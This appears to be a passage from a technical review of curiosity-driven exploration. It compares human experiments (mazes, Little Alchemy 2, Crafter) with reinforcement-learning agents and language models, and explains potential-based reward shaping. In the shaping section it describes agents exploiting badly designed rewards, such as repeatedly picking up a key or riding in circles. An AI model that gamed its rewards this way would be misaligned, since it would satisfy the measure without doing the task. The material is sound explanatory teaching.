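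Participants explored a maze of rooms without reward and were asked to understand how the rooms were connected. The first room had two doors, each leading to a room with further doors. These two rooms had 4 and 3 further doors in one version of the maze, 5 and 2 in another, and 6 and 1 in a third. Each person passed through the first room 20 times. Participants chose the door leading to the room with more doors 57 per cent of the time in the 6–1 maze and 55 per cent in the 5–2 maze, but showed no clear preference in the 4–3 maze. Someone who only counted visits would have used the first room's two doors equally in every version.

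These averages are small, but participants differed widely. Some tended not to repeat their previous choice when they were in the room with more doors. These participants also favoured that room, choosing it about 60 per cent of the time in the two more unequal mazes, while the rest chose it at close to chance. In a second experiment, the extra doors were up to three steps away, and the more systematic explorers' preference weakened with distance. They seemed to discount future discoveries much as people discount future rewards.

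Fox explains this with an exploration value E for each action in each state. It starts at 1, and each time the agent takes action a in state s, moves to s′ and chooses a′ there, it changes to

E(s, a) ← (1 − α)E(s, a) + αγE(s′, a′),

where α is a learning rate and γ discounts the future. The logarithm of E to the base 1 − α then acts as a visit count that takes account of what lies beyond. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, going through a new door into an unexplored room lowers E from 1 to 0.99, which counts as about a tenth of a visit. If nothing remains to explore beyond the door, E falls to 0.9, which counts as a full visit. The agent will therefore keep returning to doors that lead to unexplored places.

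Another possibility is that people try to spread their time evenly, whether or not they have anything left to learn. State entropy measures how evenly they do so:

H = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s),

where p(s) is the share of time spent in state s. Someone who divides their time equally among four rooms has a state entropy of 2 bits. Someone who spends 70 per cent of it in one room and 10 per cent in each of the others has 1.36 bits. Choosing actions at random does not usually maximise state entropy, because a random walker tends to linger near the start. The active pre-training method of Liu and Abbeel, which rewards an agent for reaching states far from its past experience, approximates this objective.

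The two explanations predict different behaviour late in the maze experiment. If people explore only to learn, their preference should disappear once they know the maze, whereas it should last if they want to cover the maze evenly. Among the more systematic explorers, the preference appeared by the third visit, peaked and then declined, but stayed above chance over the last ten visits. This gives some support to both explanations, although habit could also account for the remaining preference, since participants had nothing else to do.

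### Novelty, surprise and information gain

In an orderly environment, novelty, surprise and information gain all decline as a person learns, so researchers often treat them as interchangeable. But when something is permanently random, it remains surprising even after the person has nothing left to learn about it.

The novelty of a state can be written as −log₂ p(s), where p(s) is now the share of past visits that went to that state. Surprise depends on what the person expected. It is −log₂ p̂(s′ | s, a), where p̂ is their estimate of the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. A simple way to estimate this from experience is

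p̂(s′ | s, a) = (n(s, a, s′) + 1) / (n(s, a) + K),

where n(s, a) is how often the person has taken the action there, n(s, a, s′) is how often it led to s′, and K is the number of possible outcomes. The information gain from an observation is then how much it changes the estimate. Researchers measure this with the KL divergence, which shows how far one probability distribution departs from another:

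information gain = Σ p̂_new log₂(p̂_new / p̂_old).

For a fair coin, the estimated probability of each side starts at one half. After the first toss comes up heads, the estimates become two thirds for heads and one third for tails, an information gain of 0.08 bits. After 100 evenly split tosses, the next one yields about 0.00007 bits. The surprise is 1 bit both times. A person seeking information would therefore soon stop tossing the coin, while a person seeking surprise would have no reason to stop.

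Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, used this difference to build a human version of the noisy-television problem. Participants moved among images by clicking one of three discs. Six images formed a path to the goals, two were traps that led back to the start, and another 50 made up a random region where no image gave a reward. At the fourth image on the path, one disc led to a random image in this region. From there, one disc always led back to the path, and the other two led to another random image in the region.

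Participants had to reach a goal five times. The researchers told them there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but set the probabilities so that everyone would probably keep finding the same one, whose value varied between participants. Of the 57 people in the analysis, 21 found the 2-franc goal and so knew they could do better, while 17 found the 4-franc goal and had no financial reason to search further.

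During the first search, people learned to avoid the traps but went to the random region more, and its share of their moves rose by about 14 percentage points between the first and second halves. In later rounds, the 2-franc group searched longest, and their searches did not get shorter from round to round. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept visiting the region. Getting lost is unlikely to be the main reason, because at least 75 per cent of participants could correctly draw each link on the path from the traps to the last image before the goal.

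When Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted learning models to these choices, novelty explained them better than surprise or information gain. An agent that sought information gain would have stopped visiting the random region. But the 2-franc group also had a sensible reason to stay in that region, because they knew better goals existed and had not found them on the path. Even with a perfect memory, they would have needed about 220 random moves on average to see all 50 images. The visits by people who had already found the best goal are therefore stronger evidence that novelty itself attracts people.

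### Learning progress

Another possible objective is learning progress, which would lead people away from activities that are too easy or impossible to learn. *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik et al., 2021) tested for this objective in 382 people, who guessed which food various cartoon monsters liked. The monsters belonged to four families. In the easiest family, preferences depended on the one feature that varied. The second family added an irrelevant feature, and in the third, preferences depended on two features together. In the fourth, preferences were random. After 15 practice guesses on each family, participants made 250 guesses on whichever families they liked. About half had been told to expect a test, and the rest could do as they pleased.

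Ten and colleagues modelled the appeal of family i as

U_i = w_PC × PC_i + w_LP × LP_i.

PC is the share of correct answers in the last 15 guesses. LP, or learning progress, is the difference in that share between the earlier and later parts of those 15 guesses. If a person's success rate rises from 50 to 80 per cent, LP is 0.3. LP averages about zero for a family the person has mastered and for one whose preferences are random.

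The model with both terms outperformed the models with only one for more than 70 per cent of people in each group. The two groups gave learning progress about the same weight but differed in the weight they gave success. On average, people who expected a test favoured families they were getting wrong, while the others favoured families they were getting right. As a result, people who expected a test spent 37 per cent of their guesses on the random monsters, compared with 23 per cent in the other group.

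Among people guided mostly by learning progress, 64 per cent mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 per cent of those who sought out low success rates. The researchers grouped participants by their own choices, so the comparison does not prove that tracking progress caused the better results. Learning progress is also a noisy guide over so few guesses. With random answers, the success rates in two halves of about seven guesses each typically differ by around 0.26, so the impossible family would often have seemed to show progress.

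Researchers have not settled on a formula for learning progress, as the review *The Curious U* (2025) notes. They disagree, for example, about how to count a drop in performance. If the formula counts it as negative progress, the learner is driven away from the task, even though a sudden drop may mean that the task has changed and there is something new to learn. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue for counting the size of the change in either direction.

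These results seem to conflict with the attraction to the random images, but the tasks gave people different information. The monster game marked every guess right or wrong, so players could see that they were not improving on the fourth family. The image maze gave no sign of progress until a goal appeared. In both experiments, people spent more time on randomness when they had an outside reason to keep trying, whether a coming test or the hope of a better prize.

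Novelty and learning progress may also affect different decisions. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022), participants moved freely between environments with noisy but learnable sequences. People were more likely to stay where they were making more progress. When they left, both the progress they expected to make and the novelty of an environment's appearance influenced where they went next.

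### Empowerment and Little Alchemy 2

Empowerment is about what a person could do next, whether or not they have anything to learn. Formally, it is the channel capacity between actions and the states they produce,

Empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s),

where I is the mutual information, or how many bits the next state S′ reveals about the action A. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions in state s. If each action has a certain outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. Two outcomes give 1 bit and four give 2 bits. Eight buttons that produce only two different results still give 1 bit.

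Randomness reduces empowerment. If each of two buttons produces the other's result 10 per cent of the time, empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.53. A television that shows the same kind of static whatever the viewer presses gives no empowerment. However, one with 16 recognisable channels gives 4 bits, so a television can still distract an agent that seeks empowerment. The calculation can also cover sequences of actions. Picking up a key may not change what a player can do on the next move, but it increases the number of places the player could reach within twenty moves.

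Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, tested this idea with Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine two elements at a time. Fire and earth make lava, for example, and lava and sea make primordial soup. The game has 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work, or about 1 in 75. It gives no external reward. Over three weeks, the researchers recorded 4.7 million attempts by 29,493 players, who averaged 158 attempts and 51 elements, and nine of whom found all 720.

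Brändle and colleagues defined an element's empowerment as the number of other elements it can help make. Combining life and clay produces a human, which can help make 83 others, while combining life and space produces an alien, which can help make only a UFO. This count is a simplified version of the formal measure, which would be about 6.4 bits for the human and 0 bits for the alien if a player could choose freely among those outcomes.

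The main rival was an uncertainty bonus for elements the player had seldom used,

U_e = √(log T / (t_e + 1)),

where T is the total number of attempts and t_e is how often the player has used element e. After 100 attempts, an unused element scores 2.15 and one used nine times scores 0.68. The bonus for a combination is the sum for its two elements.

Players do not know in advance what a combination will make, so the researchers had to approximate their guesses. They represented each element by a list of numbers that a language program had learned from Wikipedia articles. One neural network used these lists to predict whether a combination would work, and another predicted the result. The researchers trained both on part of the game and used only their predictions for combinations they had not seen. The estimated empowerment of a combination was

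P(success) × Σ P(e | success) × empowerment(e).

A combination might seem to have a 50 per cent chance of working and, if it worked, an 80 per cent chance of making a human and a 20 per cent chance of making an alien. Its value would then be 0.5 × (0.8 × 83 + 0.2 × 1), or 33.3.

The researchers then compared each combination a player chose with a random one the player could have tried. A model with both objectives predicted the choices best, with a weight of 0.38 on empowerment and 0.22 on uncertainty. Players were also quicker to use a new element if it was empowering, and more likely to keep playing after finding one. In simulations, the uncertainty rule did barely better than random choice and worse than people. An empowerment rule did better than people, but it used the game's true list of combinations.

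Some of this apparent interest in empowerment is interest in combinations that work, since a failed combination cannot empower the player. To remove that factor, the researchers paired each successful choice with a successful alternative and each failed choice with a failed one. Empowerment still predicted the choices, but its weight was only 0.08 in this analysis, which used the game's true values. Players also strongly tended to reuse elements they had just tried, partly because the game leaves elements on the workspace after a failed combination. The researchers could not fully separate seeking uncertainty from choosing at random.

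The game also makes it hard to tell whether people want empowerment for its own sake. A player who only wanted a large collection would have good reason to make a human before an alien, because empowerment would help the collection grow.

A follow-up experiment showed how much the strategy depends on prior knowledge. One group played Tiny Alchemy, a simpler version of the game with ordinary words and pictures. Another played Tiny Pixels, which had the same combinations but with scrambled pictures and meaningless names.

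| | Tiny Alchemy | Tiny Pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 97 | 98 |
| Average attempts | 466 | 159 |
| Average elements found | 89 | 28 |
| Weight on empowerment | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Weight on uncertainty | 0.09 | 0.09 |

When the elements had no meaningful names, players showed no preference for empowering ones, while uncertainty had the same small effect as before. This may explain why experiments with slot machines so often find uncertainty-driven exploration. Slot machines offer nothing to combine or unlock, and knowledge of the world doesn't help players choose between them. Rewarding an agent for empowerment may therefore not produce human-like exploration unless the agent can also guess which things are likely to be useful.

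### Exploring with limited computation

In most realistic problems, working out the best way to explore would take far too much computation. Under a resource-rational account, people use the best strategy their cognitive resources allow. Their apparent mistakes may then reflect the effort that thinking takes, and people may explore differently because their resources differ.

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a model. They trained a neural network on many slot-machine problems until it could learn a new one from the results of its own choices. The training maximised total reward under a limit on the network's complexity,

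maximise E[Σ rₜ] subject to KL(q(W) ‖ p(W)) ≤ C.

Here W stands for the network's connection strengths, p(W) is their distribution before training, and q(W) is their distribution after training. The KL divergence between the two distributions is roughly the amount of information, in nats, needed to store what the network has learned. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

Changing the limit C produced different kinds of exploration, though nobody had programmed these strategies into the networks. Below 100 nats, the networks mostly followed estimated payouts, with a lot of noise. As C rose above 100, they behaved more and more like Thompson sampling, and from about 1,000 nats they also showed a small uncertainty bonus. The model described 32 of the 44 people in Gershman's data better than any of the alternatives, including the formula that combines directed and random exploration.

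Binz and Schulz also compared their networks with people who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain area involved in decisions. In one gambling task, two risky options pay 100 points each time but lose 125 on average, and two safer ones pay 50 and lose 25. Healthy people learn to prefer the safer options, while people with this damage keep choosing the risky ones. Networks with a tighter limit on how much they could store also chose the risky options more often. The similarity is suggestive, but brain damage can change behaviour in many ways, and the model limits only storage, not how long a network can compute.

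Limited resources might also explain the attraction to novelty in the image maze. A person can track novelty with only a rough idea of how often each image has appeared, but calculating information gain requires 174 estimates, one for where each of three actions leads from each of 58 images. In an earlier version of their paper, *Even if suboptimal, novelty drives human exploration* (January 2025), Modirshanechi and colleagues concluded that people use strategies that are suboptimal but require little computation.

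*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning With Limited Cognitive Load* describes agents that aim to learn a simpler policy that is good enough, and use Thompson sampling to find it. These agents can ignore anything that does not help them learn that policy. If people do the same, an experimenter who scores them on how well they explored the whole environment may mistake a sensible way to save effort for a failure.

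### From childhood to old age

Binz and Schulz's model also reproduces a change in exploration during adolescence. In a 2017 study by Somerville and colleagues that used the Horizon task, older adolescents sought information more strategically than younger ones, while strategic random exploration stayed about the same. Loosening the complexity limit on the model's networks produced the same pattern.

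This result may be compatible with earlier research that found children more likely than adults to seek uncertainty, because the measures are different. The Horizon task measures strategic exploration by how much more people explore when they have more choices left. A child who picks the less familiar machine 60 per cent of the time in both short and long games scores zero. An adult who picks it 45 per cent of the time in short games and 60 per cent in long ones scores 15 percentage points, despite exploring less overall. Young children could therefore explore more than adults and still be worse at judging when exploration is worthwhile. That would also fit Gopnik's view of childhood as a protected period for searching widely, when a wasted attempt does little harm.

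Random exploration declines in old age. *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* attributes this to a change in how much evidence older adults need before they choose. That would make their choices less variable without changing how much they value information.

In *Uncertainty-driven little alchemists*, Brändle, Kessler and colleagues compared how children and adults play Little Alchemy. Earlier work had found that adults tend to look for empowering elements, while the paper's title describes children as driven by uncertainty. The researchers note that children bring different experiences and assumptions to the game. Adults stopped looking for empowering elements when the names and pictures became meaningless, and a child who does not yet know what clay or steam is good for might explore by uncertainty for the same reason. Children could therefore explore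 differently from adults because of what they know, even if both are looking for the same thing.

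## Children, adults and agents exploring the same game

Little Alchemy 2 lets players combine things, but it has no map to cross and no dangers. Crafter has both. *What can AI Learn from Human Exploration?* (2023), a workshop paper by Du, Eliza Kosoy and colleagues that became a chapter of Du's thesis, used Crafter to compare how children, adults and agents explore when nobody has given them a goal.

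### The Crafter study

Du and colleagues recruited 51 children aged 6 to 10 at a museum in California and 24 adults on the Berkeley campus. Players watched a short video about the buttons and then played for up to 20 minutes, restarting whenever they died. They saw no score and could stop at any time.

The researchers trained three kinds of agent for a million steps each. NovelD earned reward for moving from familiar states to new ones, APT for reaching varied states, and the third agent for achievements and health. A fourth agent acted at random and did nothing 47.5 per cent of the time, to match the pace of human players. The researchers ran each kind 12 times, changing only the random seed.

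Five scores measured how well each player explored:

- the number of different achievements unlocked
- the same number, with more credit for achievements deeper in the tree
- breadth, which counts achievements level by level and stops at the first incomplete level
- depth, the level of the deepest achievement
- the share of the map covered.

A player who rushes to make a stone pickaxe but never drinks water would score well on depth and badly on breadth.

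The researchers then asked how much each player's behaviour had increased entropy, information gain and empowerment. They defined each state by what was in front of the player, what the player was carrying, and whether health, food, water or energy had just gone up, ignoring differences that hardly matter, such as the exact position of the trees. For each player, they counted how often each action in each state led to each next state.

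Entropy measured how evenly the player's visits were spread over the states. To measure empowerment, the researchers estimated how reliably different actions had led to different results in each state, then added up the estimates. If a player facing a tree has found that one action yields wood and another does nothing, that state contributes up to 1 bit. The total reflects control the player has already discovered, which may not be what the player was looking for.

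Information gain was an average per action,

information gain = Σ log(1 + N(s, a)) / Σ N(s, a),

where N(s, a) is how often the player took action a in state s. A player who tries ten different combinations of state and action once each gets 10 × log 2 / 10, or about 0.69. A player who repeats one combination ten times gets log 11 / 10, or about 0.24. The formula leaves out what the action led to, so pressing "sleep" in front of ten different objects earns as much as ten useful experiments. This makes it closer to a measure of novelty than to information gain in the strict sense.

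### What the players did

Adults generally scored higher than children. Scores varied more among people than among runs of any one kind of agent, but the overall ranges of human and agent scores were similar once the agents had completed over 100 times as many interactions as the people.

Among people, higher achievement scores went with higher entropy, information gain and empowerment, except that breadth had no significant relationship with information gain. No kind of agent showed such a consistent pattern. For NovelD, for instance, the three objectives correlated with the number of achievements but with none of the other scores. Map coverage was generally unrelated to the objectives in every group. Du and colleagues suggest that people may use these objectives more effectively than agents do, even agents trained on approximations of them.

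### Other explanations for the correlations

Playing time could explain much of the difference between people and agents. The researchers calculated entropy and empowerment over each person's whole session, and some children quit early. Someone who plays for 20 minutes will usually unlock more, see more states and discover more control than someone who stops after five, regardless of their motivation. Every trained agent played for a million steps, so playing time could not produce a correlation among agents. Playing time does not explain the result for information gain, because that measure tends to fall as people play longer.

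The researchers' state descriptions also link the scores to the objectives. Many achievements change what the player is carrying, which is part of the state. A player facing a tree is in a different state after making a pickaxe than before, so unlocking achievements raises entropy almost automatically.

This link should appear in agents too, but it could easily go undetected in 12 runs. With 12 points, a correlation must reach about 0.58 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, compared with about 0.40 for 24 adults and 0.28 for 51 children. Runs of one agent also vary less than people do, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

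Prior knowledge is another possible cause. About 65 per cent of the children and 54 per cent of the adults had played Minecraft, which Crafter imitates. A player who already knows that a table requires wood and a pickaxe requires a table can unlock more and gain more control without being better at exploring.

### A second analysis

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, reanalysed the study and reached partly different conclusions. They left out children under eight because the game seemed too hard for them. They also retrained the agents with a fuller view of the game, and analysed only 25 episodes from each agent's training because people had played between 5 and 28.

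| | 2023 analysis | 2025 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 51 | 26 |
| Adults | 24 | 24 |
| Runs per kind of agent | 12 | 13 |
| What trained agents could see | The cell in front, status and inventory | Every cell in the viewing window, status and inventory |
| Adults compared with NovelD and APT | Similar range of scores | Adults higher on every score |
| Objectives that correlated with people's achievements | Entropy, information gain, empowerment | Entropy, empowerment |

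The agent trained on achievements averaged about as many achievements per episode as adults, which is close to what it was rewarded for. It also beat NovelD and APT on most scores. Lidayan and colleagues conclude that intrinsic rewards could be improved.

The disappearance of information gain suggests that the earlier result was fragile. The 2025 formula averages the gain within each episode and then averages across episodes. It gives the same number as the 2023 formula when all episodes are equally long, so the two differ only in how much weight they give short episodes. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that information gain may be a poor guide to success because a player can raise it by trying many actions that have no effect.

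They also found that entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. They suggest that variety may be a better guide early in exploration and control a better guide later. However, some of this pattern comes from how the two measures are calculated. If a player goes from 100 equally visited states to 200, entropy rises only from 6.6 bits to 7.6, while total empowerment doubles if every state offers the same control. The agents also showed the pattern, though none were rewarded for empowerment, so it doesn't necessarily mean that people change what they are looking for.

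### Children who say their goals aloud

The researchers recorded what players said to themselves and used a language model to pick out questions and goals, such as needing water. In the 2023 analysis, children who voiced more goals had higher empowerment, and differences in spoken goals could account statistically for 28 per cent of the variation in empowerment (r² = 0.28). Du describes this as exploratory. The reported p-value of 0.005 is not corrected for the 12 comparisons, which covered two kinds of utterance, three objectives and two age groups. Multiplying it by 12, a strict correction, gives 0.06.

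Lidayan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.8 between the share of children's remarks that expressed goals and their average achievements, but only 10 children had said enough to be included. Questions showed no such correlation. Adults who talked more tended to do worse. Stating a goal may help a child concentrate on it, or a child who already knows what to do next may both say it and do it. An experiment could separate these explanations by asking some children to state their goals and others not to.

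### Separating control from variety

In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) tested whether people seek control by varying how much control machines offered and seeing whether people's choices changed. The participants, 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults, watched three machines turn one star into another. Each machine had a small, a medium and a large slot. One machine always made the same size of star, one made a star that matched the size of the slot, and one made random sizes. The matching machine gave the user control over three outcomes, or 1.58 bits of empowerment, and the other two gave none.

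When asked which machine they would keep for making new things, 75 per cent of adults and 49 per cent of children chose the matching one. When asked which they would keep to play with, 59 per cent of adults and 31 per cent of children chose it, with the children's choices spread almost evenly over the three machines.

This is better evidence than the Crafter correlations that adults are interested in control. It counts against the idea that empowerment drives children's free play, although one question about which toy to keep may not predict what a child would do in 20 minutes with a game.

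### Children in mazes

Before the Crafter study, Kosoy, Collins and colleagues tested children in 3D mazes built in DeepMind Lab, a program for training agents (*Exploring Exploration*, 2020). Children aged four and five explored a maze freely for three minutes and then searched the same layout for a sweet. Those who explored least covered about 22 per cent of the maze and took 95 steps on average to find the sweet. Those who covered 44 per cent took 89 steps, and those who covered 71 per cent took 66.

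The researchers compared the children's choices with depth-first search, a method that follows one path to its end before turning back to the last unexplored branch. The children's choices matched it 90 per cent of the time when they explored freely and 96 per cent when they were looking for the sweet. This suggests that a goal made them more systematic, but they always looked for the sweet after exploring freely, so practice with the maze and the controls could also explain the improvement. Even a child with no plan will match depth-first search while walking along a corridor, so high agreement is not strong evidence that children follow it.

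In another experiment, some children aged four to six found a trail of small rewards leading to the goal. Early data suggested that they explored less than children without a trail. The researchers expected these children to struggle when the direct route was later blocked, but the children did not. If this result holds up, children can follow rewards without becoming dependent on them.

These results were preliminary, and no reinforcement learning agents had yet run the mazes. In an article about the project, Kosoy, Collins and Chan (2020) described comparing agents with children as a next step. The maze studies therefore provide some evidence about children, but their claims about how agents differ were predictions.

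### Which objectives go with human-like play

Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, asked which objectives are highest in agents that behave like people. They recorded seven agents on each of three Atari games and five on a Minecraft task, 2.1 billion steps in total. The agents included some trained on the game score, some trained on curiosity, one that acted at random and one that did nothing.

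To compare agents with human players, the researchers shrank every image to 8 × 8 pixels with four levels of brightness. They then measured similarity by dividing the number of distinct images that both the agent and the people had seen by the number that either had seen. If people saw 100 images, an agent saw 200, and 50 were the same, the similarity would be 50/250, or 0.2. Even the most similar agents scored below 0.04.

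Across the 26 pairs of agent and game, similarity to people correlated at 0.89 with entropy, 0.79 with information gain, 0.67 with the game score and 0.66 with empowerment. This ranking differs from the Crafter results, where the evidence supported empowerment and one other objective. This may be partly because the similarity measure depends only on which images an agent has seen, and so favours agents that see many. It does not reflect the order in which they saw the images or what they were trying to do.

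The agent that did nothing also affects the result, because it scored close to zero on almost everything. In the published figures for Montezuma's Revenge, the correlation between entropy and human similarity is 0.83 with this agent and about 0.05 without it. When the agent is excluded from the other two games, the correlation is still about 0.8 on Breakout and 0.6 on Seaquest. These figures are rough because only six agents remain in each game, but they suggest that entropy distinguishes active agents from idle ones more reliably than it identifies the most human-like explorer.

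### Comparisons with language models

Newer studies mostly compare people with language models. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025), 517 people and five leading models of the time explored 43 small grid worlds without reward. They then had to predict hidden parts of a scene, detect changes and make plans. People did better in every world and on every kind of task. The researchers suggest that people restarted the worlds to test hypotheses, but their only evidence is a correlation.

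The gap was smaller when Samiei and colleagues asked people and models to work out which objects switch on a machine. In trials with the harder conjunctive rule that ended in the right answer, GPT-5 ran an average of 10.4 tests and people ran 11.2. The six best people averaged 8.5.

Language models can also explore for a long time without a task. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left 13 agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours each, with instructions that described them as curious and easily bored. The agents built towers, invented sports and tested the island's physics. Most learned to combine jumping with moving, which let them climb. One never stood on a raised platform and spent most of its time laying out patterns. Afterwards, the agents generally did better than newcomers on four tasks, such as building a tall tower, so they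 had learned something useful from their activities. No people explored the island, so the experiment cannot show whether the agents explored as people would.

### Turning the results into a reward

To design an intrinsic reward from these findings, researchers would have to estimate variety and control before the agent acts. The Crafter study calculated both afterwards, from a complete record. The agent would also need a description of the world in terms of what people notice, which Du and colleagues wrote by hand. The researchers would then have to fit the weight of each objective to human choices, as Brändle and colleagues did for Little Alchemy 2, and let the weights change over time if the data supported it. Finally, they would have to train an agent on this reward and compare its play with that of people whose data they had not used.

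No study appears to have done all of this, though several have tried parts of it. *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) combined information gain and empowerment in simulated agents. Their grid world had deadly lava and slippery ice on which the agent could not control where it went. An agent that sought only information gain discovered the most, but it often slid into the lava while trying to learn how the ice behaved. An agent that sought only empowerment stayed where it started. It had three actions, so any predictable square already gave it the maximum empowerment of 1.58 bits, and moving could not increase that.

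An agent given the sum of the two rewards explored most of the world and avoided the ice once it had recognised it. The benefit was smaller for a second agent, which had to learn its own description of the world from images. These simulations give a reason to combine the objectives, but they involved no human players, so they cannot show how people balance them.

In *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026) tested rewards that change during training. The agent could earn reward for changing its position, direction or load, for novelty, and for being close to the goal. A schedule that emphasised these in the order that similar motives appear in human development scored zero on both grid-world tasks. Giving all three equal weight also scored zero, so the order may not have been the main problem. An agent could earn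 some reward just by turning on the spot.

An evolutionary search for better schedules raised the average score from 0.67 with the task reward alone to 0.74 on one task, and from 0.87 to 0.90 on the other. All the schedules it found began by emphasizing novelty. That fits the suggestion that variety matters most early on, but the search selected schedules for task success and used no human data.

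*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) cites the Crafter study as evidence that empowerment describes human exploration well, but rewards its own agents for improving their model of the world. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) compares curiosity, entropy and several forms of empowerment with the later behaviour of real fruit flies, which is close to the test needed for the human data.

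## Adding human knowledge to the reward without changing the task

Reward shaping adds extra reward to the task reward to speed up learning. A designer could use it to teach the agent in the locked building that keys are useful. If the designer gives a reward of 1 each time the agent picks up the key, the agent has a reason to fetch it, but also a reason to put it down and pick it up again. With a discount factor of 0.9, repeating this forever gives a return of 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …, or about 5.3, measured from the first pick-up. Picking up the key once and leaving gives less than 2, so the best policy is now to stay in the building.

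The same thing happened in 1998, when Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point. Klassen (2016) recounts the case in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides.

### Potential-based shaping

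Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. A step from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

To see why this leaves the best policy unchanged, add up the extra rewards over an episode of N steps, discounting each in the usual way:

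(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … + γᴺ⁻¹(γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)).

The first term contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contains −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. The second also contains +γ²Φ(s₂), which cancels with part of the third, and so on. The sum therefore shrinks to

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If the potential is zero at the end of every episode, the term for the final state disappears, and the shaped return is the original return minus Φ(s₀). Φ(s₀) is fixed before the agent acts, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the best policy is still the best. The same argument works from any later state.

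In the key example, let Φ be 1 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, and let γ be 1. The extra rewards are then:

- 1 for picking up the key
- −1 for putting it down
- 0 for walking around, with or without it
- −1 for ending the episode while holding it.

Picking up the key and putting it down 50 times now earns a total of 0. If the agent picks up the key and leaves, it gains and then loses 1 for the key and gains 1 for the exit, so the total is the same as in the original task. The agent still receives a reward for finding the key long before it first finds the way out.

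The potential has to fall to zero at the end because the agent can influence how an episode ends. Suppose the building also has an open window, and leaving through it earns 1. If the agent could keep its potential of 1 at the end, fetching the key before climbing out would earn 2 instead of 1, so the agent would learn to fetch a key it didn't need. When γ is 1, the proof also requires every policy to reach an end state eventually, which a time limit ensures. In a task that never ends, γ must be below 1, and the leftover term then shrinks to zero if the potential is bounded.

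Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any extra reward without this form can make a worse policy look best in some environment. A designer who uses such a reward therefore needs to know more about the environment to be sure that it doesn't change which policy is best.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Shaping of this kind does not always speed up learning. Many agents keep an estimate, called a Q-value, of the future reward from each action in each state. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that the shaping reward has the same effect on such an agent as adding Φ(s) to its initial Q-values for each state. The potential is therefore a first guess at how good each state is. If the initial Q-values are too low, the time the agent needs to find the goal can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

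The ideal potential would be the true value of each state under the best policy, but a designer who knew those values would have little need to train the agent. In practice, designers estimate them from general knowledge. Klassen describes a grid world from the 1999 paper in which each step gives a reward of −1 and moves go in the intended direction about 80 per cent of the time. Ng and colleagues estimated the value of a square d moves from the goal as −d/0.8, so a square ten moves away had a potential of −12.5. In another version, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag. A designer could similarly raise the potential at each step in Crafter's chain from wood to diamond, or ask a language model which achievements come first.

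The theorem is about the best policy and does not restrict what the agent does while learning. An agent that receives a shaping reward for finding a key may still walk into lava on the way there. If training stops before the agent has found the best policy, the potential may also affect which mistakes remain. Shaping also does not fix a faulty task reward, because any policy that exploits the fault still ranks as high as it did without shaping.

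### Making exploration bonuses safe

The original theorem covers extra rewards that depend only on the step the agent has just taken. A novelty bonus also depends on the past, because entering a room for the tenth time earns a smaller bonus than entering it for the first. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) notes that almost all intrinsic rewards depend on the past in this way. The survey *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) acknowledges that such rewards may change the best policy, but cites extensive experiments in which they helped agents explore and learn better policies. Forbes and colleagues found that they can also do harm. In a small grid world with a cliff, an agent given the random network distillation reward kept exploring and did not learn to reach the goal, while an agent without the reward did.

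One remedy is to reduce the bonus gradually to zero, so that the agent finishes its training on the task reward alone. This restores the original best policy, but if the bonus fades before the agent has found any task reward, the agent may be no better off than it would have been without the bonus.

Forbes and colleagues instead convert the bonus into potential form. The agent receives its bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode, when it loses their total, adjusted for discounting. Without discounting (γ = 1), an agent that has earned bonuses of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 loses about 1.83 at the end. The method works for any bonus that does not depend on the agent's future actions, a condition that excludes empowerment.

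The large penalty at the end can teach the agent that places it reaches late in an episode are bad, even though it may most need to explore them. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tested a version that subtracts the average bonus at each step, which keeps the final penalty close to zero on average. They compared the methods in a MiniGrid task where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus was α/n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited a position in the current episode, with or without the key.

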